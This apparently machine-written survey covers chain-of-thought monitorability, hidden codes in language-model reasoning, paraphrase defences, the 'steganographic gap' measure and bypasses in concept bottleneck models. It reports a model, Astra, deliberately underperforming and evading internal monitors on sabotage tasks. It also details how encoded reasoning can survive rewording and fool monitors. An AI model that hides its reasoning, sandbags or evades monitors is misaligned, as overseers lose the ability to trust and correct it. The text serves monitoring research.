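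Suppose a 32-layer model is answering a multiple-choice question, and layer 20 has selected option C by the last word of the question. Layers 21 to 32 can use this result at every later position, whether or not the written reasoning mentions C. The answer can therefore depend on the question through routes other than the text, so the data processing inequality does not apply to the text.

Layers 1 to 20 cannot read the result from the stored activations. They can build on it only if the model writes a token that depends on it. That token could be "C" or any other word whose choice depends on whether the answer is C, so even this narrow channel could in principle carry a private code.

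### Reasoning that the answer needs

If the model has chosen its answer before it starts to write, the reasoning may be a justification written to fit that answer, and deleting a step might not change the answer. If the model cannot reach the answer without writing intermediate results, those results must appear in the text in some form, and corrupting them should make the answer worse.

Monitoring should work better when a model needs written reasoning to reach the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025) on tasks that models could do well only by reasoning in writing. The models struggled to do these tasks well while hiding the behaviour a monitor was looking for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that models trained to avoid detection would eventually succeed, so the finding describes models without such training.

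Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether language models need written steps to do mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer either with no reasoning or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both kinds of model did poorly on a standard set of problems. Counting gives a model thousands of extra positions at which to compute, so the counting models' poor results suggest that the content of the steps matters.

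Training can reduce a model's need for written steps without changing its architecture. Sheffield and colleagues describe research that trains a model to do in one forward pass what had taken several steps of written reasoning. The depth of the pass stays the same, but the model uses more of it and writes less.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

Another approach is to remove the question before the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short piece of reasoning, then had the same model predict the answer from that reasoning alone. The model reads the reasoning afresh, without the stored activations from the question. Any information the answer takes from the question must therefore pass through the text, so the data processing inequality applies.

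For a question with the correct answer a, the reward is

R = ln π(a | reasoning) − ln π′(a | reasoning′),

where π is the probability from the model in training and π′ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, which reads its own reasoning. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It also adjusts the model to predict the answer better from a given text. A KL penalty discourages reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to write, which makes unnatural codes less attractive.

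The table compares this model with one trained the same way, except that it could still see the question when it answered. The tasks are school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU), simpler word problems (SVAMP) and sums of fifteen numbers.

| Task | Before training | Question still visible | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
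| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Sums | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Removing the question made little difference on three of the five tasks. A simpler version of the training reached 62.2% on GSM8K from the reasoning alone, so the bottleneck itself may reduce accuracy there by only about a point. The loss on MMLU was 13 points. The starting scores probably exaggerate the gains, since the starting MMLU score of 21.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the improvement must come from learning to answer in the required format.

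Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. Accuracy fell more for the model that couldn't see the question than for the one that could, by 25 percentage points on ARC and 11 on SVAMP. Part of this difference follows from the design, because a model that can still see the question can use it when the reasoning is damaged.

On the sums, both models lost about half of their correct answers when Viteri and colleagues replaced a fifth of the characters in the reasoning. Access to the question hardly helped the ordinary model, so it must also have been relying on its written steps. The text therefore acted as a bottleneck on this task even without the special training.

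The limit on depth does not explain why the model needed to write out a running total. Adding fifteen numbers in pairs takes only four levels of addition, far fewer than a forward pass allows. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, and afterwards it wrote out a running total. It presumably needed to do this because it had not learned a faster method, and a model that had learned one could skip the running total.

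Viteri and colleagues tested whether Llama's reasoning on GSM8K was written in a code that only Llama understood by giving it to three other models. As Llama's training went on, the text made the correct answer easier to predict for Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. A private code would not have helped them. But reasoning that ends with the right answer would also pass this test, whatever the earlier steps contain. Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to match. They claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it shows how the model reached it.

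### Hidden content after a paraphrase

Researchers also apply the last section's test for private codes, rewording, to a model's own writing. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) reports how much hidden content survives it. Roger and Greenblatt built programs that hid a random string of bits in the answer to a question. Another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string.

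If the decoder perfectly recovers a long message of n bits in a fraction f of cases, the capacity is roughly fn bits. For example, a 30-bit message recovered one time in ten gives a capacity of about 3 bits. This method slightly underestimates the capacity because it gives no credit for partly correct messages, but two other estimates gave similar results. Under the right conditions, none of the methods built for the study could convey more than 3 bits per kilobyte on average after paraphrasing.

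A 500-token text is about 2 kilobytes, so at that rate it could hide about 6 bits, out of the 8,500 its tokens could carry in principle. But a single bit is enough for one yes-or-no decision, and the limit applies only to the methods that Roger and Greenblatt tried on 2023 models. As with descriptions of activations, paraphrasing also cannot remove a code that depends on which claims the text makes.

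The test measured how much programs built to hide information could hide, not whether models do so by themselves. Anthropic later looked for signs that they do in 10,000 correct mathematical solutions written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model paraphrased the reasoning, and the researchers trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the paraphrases. It was almost as accurate as a copy trained on the original reasoning, so the exact wording seems to have contributed little. The experiment covered only mathematics and one early version of one model.

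Paraphrasing while the model is still reasoning is harder. In an exploratory test, Anthropic found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks reduced accuracy by 7%, even without any paraphrasing.

Reasoning can sometimes be recovered even when the written text is unreadable. Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to write unintelligibly, then recovered much of its reasoning from its activations (*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*).

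### Reasoning in vectors

Some newer designs remove the written steps. In COCONUT, which Meta developed, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Information from high layers can then reach low ones directly, where previously it had to pass through text. If the 32-layer model above took 1,000 such steps, its opaque depth would rise from 2,624 to about 2.6 million.

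*Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) describes a related model, in which special layers turn one vector "thought" into a distribution over the next. A separate speaking process can optionally translate the thoughts into words. The answer does not depend on the translation, just as it does not depend on a description from an activation reader.

A vector can also carry far more than the 17 bits of a token, but reducing its capacity to that of a token would not make it readable. Sheffield and colleagues discuss models that reason in newly invented tokens. Each token carries no more information than an ordinary word might, yet the tokens have no meaning in any human language, so the whole chain of reasoning counts as opaque.

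Looped transformers are a less drastic change. They run the same layers several times before each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Sixty layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers, so a looped model need not be deeper than existing ones. The depth increases much more if the loops share their stored activations. Early layers at one position can then read deep results from previous positions, so the longest path of hidden computation grows with every token.

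Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The safety experts Fortune consulted were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until the reasoning was completely opaque. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

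### The decline in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that, overall, Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

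The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card as finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports tests with and without pressure to evade monitoring.

Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed. Astra's greater control over its writing could also have reduced monitorability without a change in depth. The two causes would call for different responses. A developer can limit depth by choosing another architecture, but this would not stop a model from leaving out facts it does not need to write down to reach its answer.

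OpenAI has not seen evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the argument from depth, because a model that needs few written steps can leave more of its reasoning unwritten. But a more capable model may do in one forward pass what an earlier model had to write down, so a developer would have to test each new model to find out which tasks still require written reasoning.

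## How would a bypass be detected?

A bypass can exist even when a system's outputs and concepts are accurate and its descriptions are fluent. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. To find a bypass, a tester has to change something in the system and measure the effect on the output. Each kind of bypass requires a different change.

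| Bypass | Test | Sign of a bypass | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior collapse | Give the decoder another input's code | The output stays the same | What the decoder uses the code for |
| Leakage | Round the scores, or put in the true concept values | Accuracy falls | Information in the encoder's mistakes, and any side channel |
| Side channel | Hold the code fixed and change the input | The output changes | Inputs that nobody tried |
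| Private code | Reword the message, or give it to a separately trained decoder | The decoder does worse | Codes that depend on which facts the message contains, or that both decoders learned |
| Decoder inference | Compare with a decoder that never receives the code | It does equally well | Which parts of an answer came from the code |

### Swapping, rounding and correcting

Suppose a variational autoencoder reconstructs film reviews with an average loss of 36 nats. If the loss stays at 36 when every review gets another review's code, the decoder ignores the code. If it rises to 45, the decoder depends on the code. The extra 9 nats do not measure how much information the code carries, because a wrong code can make a decoder do worse than it would with no code. Swapping one dimension at a time can show which ones the decoder ignores. But if two dimensions carry the same fact, swapping either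 alone may change little.

A more selective swap can reveal leakage. In the surgery example, the patients with scores of 0.85 and 0.95 both have a bone spur. If the decoder used the score only to determine whether there is a spur, swapping these two scores would not change its outputs, but here both predictions about surgery reverse. Rounding the scores would also reveal this leak, but it can lower accuracy even without a leak, because it removes legitimate information about uncertainty, such as a score of 0.55 for the spur.

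True concept values avoid this problem, because a decoder that has the right answer does not need to know how unsure the encoder was. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) put true values into two models that classified photographs of 25 bird species. Accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% in the model that had learned its concepts from human labels, but fell from 84.8% to 44.5% in the model that had learned them from a network trained on pictures and captions. The scores in the second model may have leaked information, or its decoder may have learned to use concepts that differ from the human ones with the same names. These figures come from single runs.

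To separate these causes, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded a model's predicted concept to "present" or "absent" and entered the result as if a person had corrected it. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about the concept, so wrong values cannot explain a fall in accuracy. They ran this test on synthetic images of robots, using a model whose concepts a language model had written. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points where they intervened, the same as when they entered the true values. Together, the two results suggest leakage.

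### A model with almost no measured leakage

The robots are either Glorps or Drents. Under a known rule, body parts such as the head and feet make each type more or less likely, so the researchers know which concepts matter. They trained four kinds of model on 12 concepts and calculated Parisini and colleagues' two leakage measures, which both compare predicted concepts with true ones. The last column of the table shows the change in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it received its own rounded answers.

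| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

By the leakage measures, the energy-based model looks the best of the four. This kind of model assigns a number, called the energy, to each combination of image, concepts and label, with a lower number for a better fit. To make a prediction, it searches for the concepts and label that minimise

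E(image, label) + E(image, concepts) + 0.01 × E(concepts, label).

The first term has 100 times the weight of the last, so the model in effect predicts the label from the image through a side channel that bypasses the concept scores. The scores therefore don't need to carry hidden information about the label, and neither leakage measure covers the side channel.

Correcting the concepts would not have exposed the bypass either. When Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every concept in a version trained on the seven concepts that best fit the rule, accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.0%. But when somebody intervenes, this model drops the two image terms and predicts the label from the concepts alone, so the test measures a way of predicting that the model hardly uses otherwise. A user could easily mistake the gain for evidence that the model had been deciding by its concepts all along.

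Giving the model its own answers triggers the same switch without changing any concept. If the label had already depended only on those answers, accuracy would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell by 6.0 points with the 12 concepts and by 11.2 with the seven. These figures cover only the robots the researchers chose for intervention, whose predictions were the most likely to change. They may also understate the effect, because a prediction that changes from wrong to right cancels one that changes from right to wrong. Counting changed predictions would avoid this cancellation.

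The test alone cannot identify the kind of bypass, because the concept embedding and probabilistic models lost even more accuracy. Those two models pass the decoder a vector for each concept, which can carry extra information about the image. Their higher leakage scores fit this explanation, while the energy-based model's low scores suggest a route outside the concepts. The comparison is tentative because the leakage scores come from one training run.

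A more direct test would hold the concepts fixed and change the image. The tester would have to keep the formula's usual weights, because the model's own intervention procedure removes the image terms and would therefore remove the side channel during the test. With those weights, the label should mostly follow the new image.

The plain model shows the opposite mismatch. Its scores carried some extra information about the label, but its decoder evidently did not use it, because replacing the scores with rounded answers changed nothing. The concept embedding model is a clearer example. Its training images included only six of the ten foot shapes, and none of its concepts described the other four. A simple classifier trained on its vectors could still distinguish pointy from flat feet among the unfamiliar shapes with about 99% accuracy, but the model's own decoder made little use of this information.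 In one run, the difference between pointy and flat feet moved the decoder's output by 8.4 logits for familiar shapes but only 0.1 for unfamiliar ones.

### Rewording can fail in both directions

Rounding has no direct equivalent for text, so testers usually reword the message and check whether the decoder still succeeds. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, planted known codes to test how well this works. They trained a language model to summarise loan applications and, in a separate step, to accept or reject each applicant from the summary. In the artificial data, the right decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries never stated this, but each contained one of six hidden signals for it. Decisions based on the financial details alone could be about 70%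 accurate.

Every model was 100% accurate on the original summaries. The table shows each model's accuracy after a light rewording and after a heavy one intended to disrupt any hidden signal.

| What carried the signal | Light rewording | Heavy rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capital or small letters | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
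| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral tone, or doubts about invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Light rewording completely removed only one of the six codes. Even heavy rewording hardly affected the last two, whose signals were in the summary's claims.

Heavy rewording also lost or changed relevant information in 16% of the summaries, as judged by a language model. In one, annual expenses became monthly expenses. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the rewording removed either a code or ordinary facts. The same doubts apply to Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which a model trained on paraphrased reasoning did almost as well as one trained on the original. Anwar and colleagues add that a base model might not learn to read a code from a limited number of examples, which would also make the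 two results similar.

These codes were planted, so they may be sharper than codes that arise during ordinary training. The experiment shows that rewording can miss a code, but it doesn't show how often rewording would miss one.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose comparing what two readers can do with the same message. The receiver is the model that may know a private code. The monitor is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. Both attempt the same task, with and without the message. If X is the task, Z the message and U a reader's best average score, the message is worth

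I_receiver = U_receiver(X, Z) − U_receiver(X),

I_monitor = U_monitor(X, Z) − U_monitor(X).

These are forms of usable information, with a practical score such as accuracy in place of log-probability. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_monitor.

Dividing by I_receiver gives a normalised gap, which is the share of the message's value to the receiver that the monitor cannot get.

Suppose the receiver answers 60% of questions correctly without the message and 90% with it, while the monitor improves from 50% to 65%. The message raises the receiver's accuracy by 30 points and the monitor's by 15, so the gap is 15 points and the normalised gap is 0.5. Comparing only the final scores would give a difference of 25 points, but 10 of those points are there because the receiver is already better at the task without the message.

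The receiver's score without the message also tests for decoder inference. If the receiver still scored 90% without the message, the message would add nothing to its accuracy, however informative it looked. For a decoder that has always received a code, the fairest comparison is a decoder trained without one, because removing the code gives the original decoder an unfamiliar input, which may itself lower the score.

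Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its written reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 points. For an ordinary monitor reading the same text, the normalised gap between the monitor's gain and the model's was 0.92. A monitor that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

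The gap depended on more than the number of unknown words. When the receiver used only "Sun" and "Moon" and both were unknown to the monitor, the gap was 0.70, although that monitor also lacked just two words. Presumably, the rest of a code is easier to work out once part of it is known.

### Monitor effort and trained paraphrasers

A monitor may be able to work out a code if it reasons for longer. Anwar and colleagues tested this on the "Sun" and "Moon" texts by adding the word "Wait" to the monitors' reasoning until it reached a set number of tokens. As this number rose, the gap shrank and the monitors explicitly identified the code more often. A gap measured with a monitor that reasons only briefly can therefore overstate how well a model has hidden something.

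An unfamiliar style can have the same effect. Across the six loan codes, the receivers were 27 to 52 points more accurate than a monitor trained on ordinary summaries, so the comparison detected every code, including the two that survived rewording. But for the headings code, the monitor did badly partly because the summaries were long and cautious, unlike those it was trained on. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap between it and the receiver fell from 52 points to about 35.

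Anwar and colleagues also trained a small language model to paraphrase the coin texts. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalized it whenever the receiver's answer changed, so it could not succeed just by destroying information. The model nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the monitor. A paraphraser trained without the reward for reducing the gap did not do this.

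### What a small gap can miss

The gap depends on the task. In another test, Anwar and colleagues replaced each letter in a model's reasoning with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, which left the numbers readable. A monitor could still use the numbers to solve the math problems, so the gap for that task was near zero. When the task was to find sentences in which the model mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply as the researchers encoded more words. A tester who checks only whether the reasoning helps with the answer would miss a private message about something else.

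The gap can also be small because a weak monitor has more room to improve than the receiver. With plain reasoning, a weak monitor sometimes gained more than the receiver, which made the gap negative. If a receiver gains 20 points, five of them from a private code, and a weak monitor gains 20 from the plain text alone, the gap is zero despite the code. But a large gap may mean only that the monitor is less capable. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several monitors. The strongest monitor is not always the best choice, since GPT-4.1 monitors read a fine-tuned GPT-4.1's cipher somewhat better than GPT-5 monitors did.

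The receiver may also perform badly on purpose during the test, which would hide the advantage the code gives it. If the message affects the receiver's behavior only after the test ends, the scores will not reflect that effect.

A language-model monitor may also notice what a person would not. In one version of the loan task, training led a model to signal the decision through the tone of its summaries. An untrained copy could predict the decision from them equally well, about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. A bank employee might read the same summaries without realising that their tone determined the outcome. That would still be a bypass as defined here, because the definition depends on what a person reads. Finding it would require human monitors or models that imitate them.

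### Estimates and unnatural inputs

Measuring information in a code with many dimensions is difficult, whichever definition the tester chooses. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C),

the information that all the predicted concepts Ĉ together provide about the label Y beyond the true concepts C. Unlike measures that take one or two scores at a time, this includes leaks that appear only when a decoder combines several scores. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from C and another to predict it from Ĉ and C, then subtract the second one's loss from the first's.

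Neither classifier is perfect, so each loss exceeds the true entropy by some error. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, the estimate is I(Y;Ĉ|C) + e₁ − e₂. Suppose the true leakage is 0.05 nats and the first error is 0.04, but the second is 0.12 because that classifier has more inputs and overfits. The estimate is then −0.03, although information cannot be negative.

Makonnen and colleagues got some negative estimates in tests on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell as they reduced the true leakage, but their size and stability depended on the type of classifier. Such estimates are better for comparing similar models than for showing that leakage is exactly zero. A simpler classifier gives steadier results but can miss more leakage. For example, the leakage score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses linear classifiers,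 so it would miss a leak that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

Interventions don't require estimating information, but they can give the decoder inputs unlike any it saw in training. If a tester sets all ten X-ray findings to extreme values, the decoder may behave oddly just because no patient has ever had that combination. Swapping scores between real patients reduces this problem, though the resulting combination may still be unusual.

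An intervention can also be too weak to show whether the decoder uses a concept. The robot images are only 32 pixels wide, and the encoders could not detect whether a robot had knees. The probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Because it learned these vectors from the encoder's detections, the two vectors for knees were almost identical. Changing "absent" to "present" therefore barely altered the decoder's input, so an unchanged output would not show that the decoder does not use the concept.

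The quality of the corrections also matters. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections to the robots' concepts from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. Across the sets of seven and 12 concepts, the expert's corrections improved the plain model 42% as much as perfect corrections did, and the language model's only 11% as much. With the seven concepts alone, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Its mistakes were mostly about knees, the concept that most often needed correction. A tester who relied on the language model's corrections might wrongly conclude that the model being tested does not respond to its concepts.

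### Tests used in training, and tests to repeat

A test becomes less informative once training rewards the model for passing it. A model trained to reduce the steganographic gap could write more clearly, but it could also use the message less effectively itself during the test, or learn phrases that only the training monitor can interpret. Guide Labs' steering scores may also be less informative because training rewarded them directly. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use their measure in reverse, to train a model that is harder to monitor. A tester should therefore keep some monitors, tasks and interventions out of training.

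Further training can also make an earlier test result obsolete. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which a model first signalled an applicant's nationality through tone, which other models could read. After much more reinforcement learning, it switched to a private code that a base model could not read as well. A test early in training would have found no private code.

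Developers should repeat any check whose result depends on learned weights, because after further training the decoder may stop using its code, the scores may begin to leak information, or the wording may acquire a second meaning. They should also repeat the comparison with a decoder that never receives the code, using a newly trained one, because further training can teach a decoder to guess what it once had to read. If the architecture rules out a side channel, that result remains valid until someone changes the architecture or the way the model makes predictions. In the energy-based model, for example, changing the three weights in its formula is enough to open or close the route from the image.
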